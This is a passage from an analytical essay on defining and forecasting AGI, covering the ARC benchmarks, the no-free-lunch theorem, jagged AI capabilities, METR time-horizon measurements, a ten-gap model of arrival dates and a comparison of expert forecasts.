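Many people who think AGI has arrived complain that sceptics produce a new test whenever AI passes the old one. In their *Nature* article, Chen and colleagues call it dogmatic to keep giving up one prediction of failure after each success and making another about the next task. Forrester makes this complaint about Marcus because Marcus had helped develop a published definition of AGI but answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks in his own bet.

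The dates partly clear Marcus. The bet is about ten months older than the definition, so he didn't invent harder tasks after Astra had succeeded at easier ones. Astra's inability to keep what it had learned would probably also have counted against it under the definition. Still, someone with two standards can always cite whichever one a model has not yet met. Marcus's position would be stronger if he said which standard he considers decisive.

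Chollet and his colleagues can answer that they have kept the same definition since 2019 and that their tests only sample what it covers, just as a driving examiner can choose a new route without changing what it means to drive well. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target", so each new test is meant to find what remains of that gap.

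Models also learn the format of old tests, which is a practical reason to replace them. While checking a version of Gemini 3, the foundation noticed that the model matched numbers to the right ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, but they can't say whether that was deliberate or how much it helped. A high score on a familiar kind of puzzle is weaker evidence that a model can handle new kinds, so asking for a fresh test is an ordinary precaution.

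A new test should be no harder for people than the one it replaces, though, and here the ARC series is open to criticism. People needed about 30 seconds for a task in the first version, five minutes in the second and eight minutes for a game in the third. Their success rates fell too, from nearly 100% to 60% and then 42%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first comes from only two people and a player must finish every level of a game, but they suggest that the tasks became harder for regular humans. The designers kept their promise that at least two people could solve everything, but that is a much weaker condition than "easy".

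That drift is evidence of progress by Chollet's criterion. If designers must use harder tasks to find a gap, then fewer easy tasks defeat AI, at least among abstract puzzles. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that models still get everyday questions wrong when asked them enough times.

The charge of dogmatism is right if the standard of comparison rises with the machine's ability, or if a sceptic would let no result count in favour of AGI. The sampling reply is right if AGI was defined beforehand, people find the new tasks as easy as the old ones, and the tester can say what result would end the search. By these criteria, ARC Prize did not retreat in September. It had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and when Astra did so well, it called the result a major milestone and conceded that its prediction about efficiency had been wrong.

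The foundation's next tests may be harder to defend. It is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Both are well worth measuring, but regular humans find neither easy. If failing at them became a reason to deny that a model was AGI, the model would no longer be compared with regular humans, and Chen and colleagues would have a good case.

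## Whether any system could meet the standard

Testing a system for flaws can show only that they are rare. Whether a system could have none is partly a mathematical question, and people who think it couldn't often cite the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version of the theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search and optimisation in 1997.

Suppose a program has studied some pictures, each labelled yes or no, and must predict the labels of $n$ more. There are $2^n$ ways to label the new pictures. If all of them count equally, each of the program's guesses is right in exactly half of the cases. For any program $A$, therefore,

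$$\frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{f}\mathrm{acc}(A,f)=\frac{1}{2}$$

where $f$ runs through the possible labellings and $\mathrm{acc}(A,f)$ is the share of guesses that are right. The best learning program in the world gets a half. So does a program that always answers yes, and so does one that finds the pattern in the old pictures and then predicts the opposite.

But nearly all of these labellings have no pattern. A labelling of $n$ pictures is a string of $n$ bits, and fewer than one string in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. The average is therefore almost entirely over noise, which nobody could predict better than by tossing a coin. The world is much more regular. Bread that fed people yesterday usually feeds them today, and a learner that expects such regularities will do better here than one that doesn't.

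The theorem shows that learning requires assumptions, and that assumptions that help with some problems hurt with others. So no system can be good at every conceivable problem. But the theorem doesn't limit how many real-world problems one system can handle.

### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues (2026), one of them Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each. This assumes that effort spent on one task does little for the others. Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can do harm when they compete for the same capacity.

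Their more provocative claim is that people aren't general either. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as moving about, planning and understanding what we see, and we call that range "general" because we can't perceive what lies outside it. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess by any standard except the human one, since it's no longer hard to write a program that beats him. People also can't echolocate as well as some animals can.

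When LeCun argued this publicly in December 2025, Hassabis replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the objection is that the brain is general because, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer that can carry out any computation), it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. They answer that real brains have little of each and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

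Chess shows how both sides can be right. A patient person with pencil and paper could follow the simple steps of a program that checks ten million positions before each move. At one position a minute for 2,000 working hours a year, a single move would take about 83 years. This person can play better than Carlsen in Hassabis's sense, but obviously not in LeCun's.

Neither sense is much use for defining AGI. Hassabis's would include a home computer from the 1980s, which is also a universal machine if we ignore the limits on its memory and time, while LeCun's would exclude every finite system. Most people want to know how much a system can learn to do with the time and data it will actually have. By that measure humans are remarkably broad, though "general" overstates their breadth.

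It follows that no system can be free of shortcomings over all conceivable tasks, but one might meet the weaker requirement of having no shortcoming that people don't also have. People are finite learners subject to the same theorem, yet nearly every adult combines the ordinary human abilities in one brain that runs on about 20 watts, so the theorem can't rule out a machine with the same combination of abilities. It doesn't show whether a language model could become such a machine.

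Goldfeder and colleagues' goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is in one respect as demanding as the strict standard. Such a system must be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", so it cannot have a permanent gap in its abilities. But it need not master all the tasks together. A strict definition of AGI requires one system to have all the abilities at the same time, which might be harder than acquiring them one by one.

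### Abilities that get in each other's way

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but their minds change so quickly that they are poor at long-term planning. She expects similar limits in machines.

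One such conflict is well known in machine learning. A neural network that keeps adjusting its weights to new experience tends to overwrite what it learned before. Companies avoid this by freezing the weights after training, which protects old knowledge but prevents lasting learning. Gopnik's trade-off therefore affects lasting learning, the ability that current models most plainly lack.

However, a machine has options that a child doesn't. The same model can answer at once or reason for an hour. Its operator can freeze one copy and let another learn. A system can also contain several specialists and send each task to the right one. Goldfeder and colleagues concede the last point when they write that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example through separate modules. That exception is large because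 the strict standard doesn't require an undivided mind, and even the brain is, in their words, "a system of systems".

Models from different companies already have slightly different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that on Epoch AI's index, Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A product that used Astra for proofs and Fable for programs would be a little better than either. It still wouldn't remember anything from last month, because combining models can't supply an ability that all of them lack.

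Switching between specialists also introduces errors. If each specialist succeeds at 95% of its own tasks, but the dispatcher picks the right one only 90% of the time and the wrong one always fails, the system succeeds at about 86%. Some work can't be divided this way. For example, someone who runs a long project has to both stick to a plan and notice when it has become a bad one. Gopnik's point is a good reason to expect even performance across tasks to be hard to achieve, but she hasn't shown that it is impossible.

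### What has closed

Neither argument settles the matter, so the record of how systems have improved counts for a lot. Many weaknesses that critics listed between 2023 and 2025, such as poor performance on the ARC puzzles, have gone or nearly gone. GPT-4 scored 40 out of 100 for mathematics under *A Definition of AGI*, and models now solve research problems. The table compares Astra with its predecessor on six tests from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement.

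| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Finding passages in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| Reading printed scores of string quartets | 19% | 84% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Professional work (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% |

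Astra's scores range from 97.6% to 41.4%, but that range by itself is weak evidence of jaggedness because OpenAI gives no human scores that would put the tests on one scale. The change between the two models is more informative. The gap between the mathematics and AutomationBench scores shrank from 65 points to 56, partly because mathematics had almost no room left to improve. The string quartets show that a gap can close suddenly once a developer works on it.

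False statements have become rarer too, though it is hard to say by how much. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, Astra has an error rate of 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol has one of 12.2%. From the company's description, the benchmark seems to measure false claims a model makes about its own abilities. It is less informative about invented court cases or misquoted books, the errors most users complain about.

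Lasting learning is the clearest remaining weakness. OpenAI has given Astra an experimental feature in Codex that keeps notes across context windows and lets the model search earlier windows, so a long programming job no longer depends on one repeatedly compressed summary. This is a better workaround than the summary, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

### Reliability over long tasks

LeCun has an argument that models like these can't be reliable for long, and Goldfeder and colleagues repeat it. If a model makes an error at each step with probability $e$, it gets through $n$ steps without one with probability

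$$P=(1-e)^n$$

A model that makes one error in a thousand steps completes 5,000 steps correctly less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Programmers often make mistakes but still deliver working code, because failing tests reveal bugs and the programmers fix them. Models can also run tests and fix their own bugs.

The best evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, usually six times per task, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

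$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success and $\beta$ is the steepness of the decline. The constant $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A week-long horizon doesn't mean that the model works for a week, since models that succeed are typically several times faster than people.

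One result from this work counts against LeCun's formula. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If chance slips had caused the failures, six runs of a task with even odds of success would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. GPT-5 failed mostly on particular tasks that it couldn't do however often it tried, so its abilities were jagged even within a set of tasks that looks uniform.

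The length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has grown very quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January she had guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026. METR published harder tasks and new estimates on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best recent models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

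The exact horizon lengths are much less certain than the trend. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold increase in the horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

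Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. The curve puts the 80% horizon at $h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that is ten hours if $\beta$ is 1 and only four if $\beta$ is 0.6. At 99%, where 99 replaces 4 in the formula, the horizon falls to 24 minutes and about one minute. These last figures are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks and depend heavily on the method. But they do show how a model could finish a week's work half the time and still sometimes fail at short tasks that people hardly ever get wrong.

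### Judgement and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have a result that a program can check. METR compares the person in its tests to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It also warns that time horizons will differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

The companies' own data suggest that the difference is large. According to Faisal, OpenAI admitted in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates that extrapolate METR's results to the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's comparison doesn't establish that the models are worse than people by those factors. Some of the employees' tasks may be impossible, an objection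 he discusses, and a competent stranger without the background would fail at many of the others.

Comparing AI systems with the people who do the work is more informative. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models in eleven fields, from chip design to law. The best model scored 12%, though they designed the benchmark to be very hard.

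Judgement looks like the weakest part. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November update, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving here too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are only a few tasks of this kind, so any estimate of the pace of improvement would be guesswork.

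Only some of these weaknesses are blatant. Hardly any adult could design an evaluation that METR would use, so a model's failure to do so isn't blatant, and neither is a low score on GDPx. The inability to learn lastingly is blatant, unless notes make up for it. The wrong answers to everyday questions that Google DeepMind found in all 18 models it tested in November are also blatant, to the extent that people make fewer such mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra's trouble telling what a user wants is probably blatant too, though Mowshowitz reported it from experience and not from a controlled test. The newest models therefore still fail the strict standard even when compared with an ordinary adult, but for far fewer reasons than models did in 2023.

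### Would the last gap close too late to matter?

If models are already far ahead of people in some areas, they may be far ahead in most by the time their last blatant gap closes. A system that met the strict standard would then be superintelligent, meaning better than the best people at practically everything, and people using that standard would call a system AGI only after the event the term was meant to mark.

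Write $a_i$ for a system's level at ability $i$, on a scale where a typical adult is at zero. If all abilities improve at the same rate, then when the weakest reaches zero, ability $i$ will be at

$$a_i-a_{\min}$$

When the system's weakest ability reaches the human level, each stronger ability will exceed that level by as much as it now exceeds the weakest one. For mathematics that lead would be enormous. So the claim is right in one respect, which is that a system like Astra can't meet the strict standard by being average at everything. By the time its memory is good enough, it will be far better than most people at mathematics.

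"Nearly everywhere" is harder to defend. Abilities improve at different rates, because developers can concentrate on the worst ones. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the score for reading string quartets rose by 65 points, while the score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose only from 94.6% to 96.0%. If somebody solved lasting memory next month, the other abilities would be about where they are now.

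If GPT-6.2 Astra gained an adult's memory and an adult's reliability with everyday questions and requests, and nothing else changed, it might well meet the strict standard when compared with an ordinary adult. Few people would call it superintelligent, because it could still perform worse than Epoch's employees, and it could still design evaluations that METR had no use for.

A system that learned on the job might soon pick up the judgement it lacks, and its operator could copy what one instance had learned to all the others. The two milestones could then be only months apart, but a government or a company might still want to know about the first before the second arrived.

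Whom an AGI is compared with matters more than how strictly the standard is applied. If it may have no shortcoming compared with the best human in each field, it must at least equal every champion and every great scientist at once, and it will surpass many of them. The strict standard then amounts to superintelligence, or something very close to it, but it doesn't if the comparison is with an ordinary adult.

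### Will jaggedness last?

The strongest reason to expect AI abilities to stay uneven is the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the result, as it can for a program or a proof. It works badly when success is vague or takes years to show, as with the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the same may not be true of work that is harder to check. If this continues, models will improve most where they are already strong.

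Developers also have a financial reason to leave some weaknesses unfixed. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models pay for themselves, and they deliberately left government, real estate and insurance out of their benchmark. A developer who agrees with them has little reason to fix a weakness that mainly affects insurance work. Much ordinary work also depends on information nobody has written down, such as what a client said at lunch or why the last attempt failed. Even a more capable model lacks this information until someone gives it access.

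The opposite case rests on AI doing the research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. METR examined Anthropic in October. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The argument is that this extra research effort could let developers work on every remaining gap, including those not worth a human researcher's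 time.

That evidence is hard to assess from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Doubling overall progress also needn't make progress more even. Automated researchers have uneven abilities, and people at OpenAI still decide which ideas and results to pursue. If automated researchers are best at experiments with a clear score, they will first improve the abilities that can be clearly scored.

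Blatant shortcomings, though, are easy to recognise. Any adult can tell whether an assistant remembered the wheelchair or counted the letters correctly. Developers can turn such failures into tests, and automated researchers can then work on them, even if nobody can write a test for good taste in research. The difficulty of checking results is therefore a much better reason to expect lasting gaps in expert judgement than in abilities every adult has.

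Some blatant gaps could still remain because certain failures are slow or expensive to test for, and because developers can fix only the failures they have found. Forgetting may show up only after weeks, so each trial of a new kind of memory is slow. Often only the person using a system can tell that it has misread what they want, and testing with people costs more than running a program. A gap may close suddenly after years without progress, or gradually along with everything else. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* calls these patterns "crashing waves" and a "rising tide". A developer who sees no progress can't tell how soon a sudden improvement will come. On present evidence, a machine with no blatant gap by the standard of an ordinary adult looks achievable, but one whose abilities are all equally strong looks unlikely.

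## How the definition moves forecasts of arrival

If developers eventually close every blatant gap, AGI arrives under the strict standard when the last one closes, and under a tolerant standard once enough of them have closed. Two people can therefore agree on how fast AI is improving and still forecast arrival dates years apart.

### Ten gaps

Imagine a system with ten gaps. Each closes at a random moment, independently of the others, after three years on average. The waiting times are exponential, which means that a gap that has been open for years is no closer to closing than it was at the start. While all ten are open, the first closes after 3/10 of a year on average. The next takes a further 3/9 of a year, and so on until one gap is left, which takes another three years by itself. With $n$ gaps and an average wait of $m$ years for each, the expected time until $k$ of them have closed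 is

$$T_k=m\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n-k+1}\right)$$

Half the gaps have closed after about 1.9 years, nine after 5.8 and all ten after 8.8.

The probabilities at a given moment are even further apart. After three years, each gap has a 63% chance of having closed. There is an 88% chance that at least five have closed, but only about a 1% chance that all ten have. Someone who requires half the gaps to have closed would be fairly confident that AGI had arrived, while someone with the same beliefs about the machine who requires all ten would be almost certain that it hadn't.

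The workaround standard gives an earlier date than the strict one because either a repair or a workaround is enough for each gap. If a workaround also takes three years on average, independently of the repair, the first of the two arrives after a year and a half on average. The system then has a repair or a workaround for all ten gaps after an average of 4.4 years.

The strict date also depends on how many gaps there are. With twenty gaps of the same kind, the last closes after 10.8 years, and with a hundred it closes after 15.6. The time until half have closed barely changes, from 1.9 years to 2.1. So a sceptic who discovers more independent weaknesses has good reason to forecast a later date for strict AGI, while a tolerant forecaster can almost ignore them. Splitting one weakness into five that will all close together does not change the forecast.

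### When gaps close together

Real gaps are not independent. Four of the ten might be that the system forgets a project, can't learn a trade on the job, never learns its user's tastes and repeats mistakes someone has corrected. A solution to continual learning could close all four at once. That would leave seven separate waits, and the last would end after 7.8 years instead of 8.8. The improvement is modest because the other six gaps still have to close, and continual learning may itself be the last problem solved.

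Automated AI research could do much more, since it might speed up work on everything. Suppose it begins in two years and makes every remaining gap close six times as fast, so the average wait falls from three years to six months.

| Gaps closed | Years, at a steady pace | Years, with the speed-up after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Five of ten | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Nine of ten | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| All ten | 8.8 | 3.1 |

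The most tolerant and the strictest of these forecasters now disagree by about a year and a half, down from nearly seven years. If the speed-up did not apply to one gap, perhaps because no computer could check progress on it, all ten would close after about 4.2 years.

This explains why people who expect AI to automate its own development soon tend to be impatient with arguments about definitions. Given their assumptions, that impatience is justified. For anyone who expects steady progress, the choice of definition can affect the forecast more than the evidence from any single new model.

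Requiring greater reliability also delays the forecast arrival. Time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and a model's 80% horizon is perhaps a quarter to a tenth as long as its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore adds two to 3.3 doublings, or seven months to a year. Requiring 99% adds between two years and a little over three, if the trend continues and the curves keep their shape that far out.

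### What forecasters have predicted

In April 2026 Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that he estimated OpenAI was "70-80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years and said it was "still going to be jagged". He also set a minimum, that AI can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His definition allows any amount of unevenness above the human level, but only the word "almost" allows for tasks on which AI falls below it.

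Legg gave an even chance that minimal AGI, a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, would arrive by 2028. Hassabis, who works at the same company, said in 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029. Their dates nearly coincide, but Hassabis has required AGI to have the range of the best humans in history. If he still had that requirement in mind, he must expect either faster progress than Legg does or very little time between AI that matches a typical person and AI that matches the best humans.

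When ARC-AGI-3 came out and the leading models scored below 1%, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra later scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Chollet called progress twice as fast as he had expected and brought his forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), but he did not change his definition.

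A forecaster who relied on other measurements might not have changed their forecast at all. Pixel Magazine points out that Epoch AI's index ranked Astra clearly first among the models it covers, while a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" and predicts two narrower events. The first is the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. They think this will probably happen in 2027. The second is the arrival of an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they give a 35–65%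 chance of happening before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

The latest large survey gives far later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) about AGI. Its definition requires a system to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This definition allows a system to fall short on up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but it exempts no occupation, so an AI that met the standard in every desk job except a notary's would not qualify.

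The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts put a 25% chance on a date before 2039 and 25% on one after 2065. Including the 20% chance of no AGI this century, they gave AGI even odds of arriving by the late 2050s.

Two long-running Metaculus questions are often called its weak and full AGI questions. The weak one requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in a school mathematics exam and explore an old video game. The full one requires a system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score highly on exam and programming questions, and control a robot that assembles a model car. Each question resolves only when one system meets every requirement, so the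 date depends on the last requirement to be met, which for the full question may well be assembling the car. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites an estimate that combines markets on Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, and gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. An average across questions with different requirements isn't a forecast for any one of them.

| Forecaster | Date made | What has to arrive | Gaps tolerated | Predicted date |
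|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Late 2025 | The cognitive tasks most people typically do | Anything most people can't do | 50% by 2028 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined | December 2025 | AGI, as each question defines it | Depends on the question | 50% by 2030 |
| Hassabis | 2026 | The range of the best humans in history | Flaws that take experts months to find | 2028 or 2029 |
| Brockman | April 2026 | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | A few, and any unevenness above the floor | Within a couple of years |
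| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals in every desk occupation | A tenth of the tasks in each occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Chollet, before Astra | Spring 2026 | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently | None | Would move with rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 |
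| Chollet, after Astra | September 2026 | The same | None | Earlier than he had thought |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Any that don't hold back AI research | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Very few | 35–65% before 2028 |

The stricter definitions don't have the later dates, as they would if definitions explained most of the spread in forecasts. One of the most demanding definitions in the table has one of the earliest dates.

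### Seventy years between two wordings

The best-known example of a forecast that depends on wording is a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. For that question, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

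AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to beat people at every occupation 69 years later than at every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can beat people at every task can beat them at every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility. Since the occupation definition isn't stricter, these dates don't show that a slightly stricter definition can move AGI by 69 years, though people often quote them as proof of it.

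Part of the explanation is probably what the questions brought to mind. "Task" suggests something short with a clear end, whereas "occupation" suggests a surgeon or a teacher, with all the judgement and responsibility involved. The people who answered about occupations also had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which directs attention to the gap that would take longest to close. In the ten-gap example, they may have been thinking about the tenth gap while the others thought about a typical one, even though both questions were about when the tenth would close.

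The form of the question also had a huge effect on the answers, according to the AI Futures Project. Half the respondents gave the years in which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and half gave the chances for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The analysts then fitted a curve to each response and averaged the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* later reported that using the median instead of that average changes the result considerably, though its author had very little confidence that the change was an improvement. More flexible curves made hardly any difference. The reanalysis favours pooling the task and occupation answers into one forecast and, with much more confidence, showing how widely individual answers vary.

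Even the 2047 date was unstable, since the same question had given 2060 a year earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but AI Impacts also widened its sample from two conferences to six, so some of the 13-year change may come from surveying different researchers rather than from researchers changing their minds.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late, and differing definitions can't explain the error, because everybody knew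 what solving such a problem meant.

### Words, measurements and the world

Replacing the word "AGI" with what each speaker means by it can help sort these disagreements. Sloan says language models do a vast number of things, and Walsh says they fail at things an eight-year-old can do. Both can be true of Astra, so their disagreement about whether it is AGI is largely about what the word means.

The same exercise gives a different result for the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. An AI that met the project's standard of being better than top experts at virtually all tasks would almost certainly meet the institute's threshold of outperforming 90% of professionals at 90% of their tasks. The institute's extra conditions on price, commercial availability and agreement among the panel could add some years, but not plausibly the two decades or more between the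 forecasts. So the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

They also had different evidence, because the experts answered in the spring and Lifland and colleagues wrote in November, after METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. From that estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their own models had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. This speed-up is the common cause in the ten-gap example, and it explains why their two dates are so close together. Both dates therefore depend heavily on one estimate with a wide margin of error. With the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher held fixed, the other methods they tried gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

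A third kind of disagreement can arise when forecasters share a definition and a trend line but differ on how far along the line a system must be to meet the definition. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. The definition stayed the same. Part of the change came from faster progress, but Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did.

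Track records are relevant to the disagreements about the world. Todd scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that most had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts also underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18. At the same ratio, Brockman's forecast of a couple of years becomes two to six, or roughly 2028 to 2032. Todd's own forecasts were better than most but still too low. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

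Panellists in the institute's survey made a similar forecasting error. They predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be between three and four hours, but METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

This record is a good reason to distrust the 2050 date, but it is weaker evidence about the last gap than about the early ones. Most of the questions that have resolved so far concern mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest. In the ten-gap example, the first five gaps always close quickly, and a forecaster who extrapolated from them would expect the tenth to close far too soon. Todd also notes that he and most others correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

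*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, treats continuing disagreement about whether AGI has arrived as evidence that it hasn't. It argues that the debate would end if AI had really crossed the threshold, yet even OpenAI's executives give different answers about how near AGI is. The essay also lists four rival definitions, including one based on how far AI accelerates research, which it attributes to Anthropic. That list undermines the argument, because an AI could satisfy one definition years before another, and people who preferred the unmet definition would keep arguing.

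### Forecasting something more concrete

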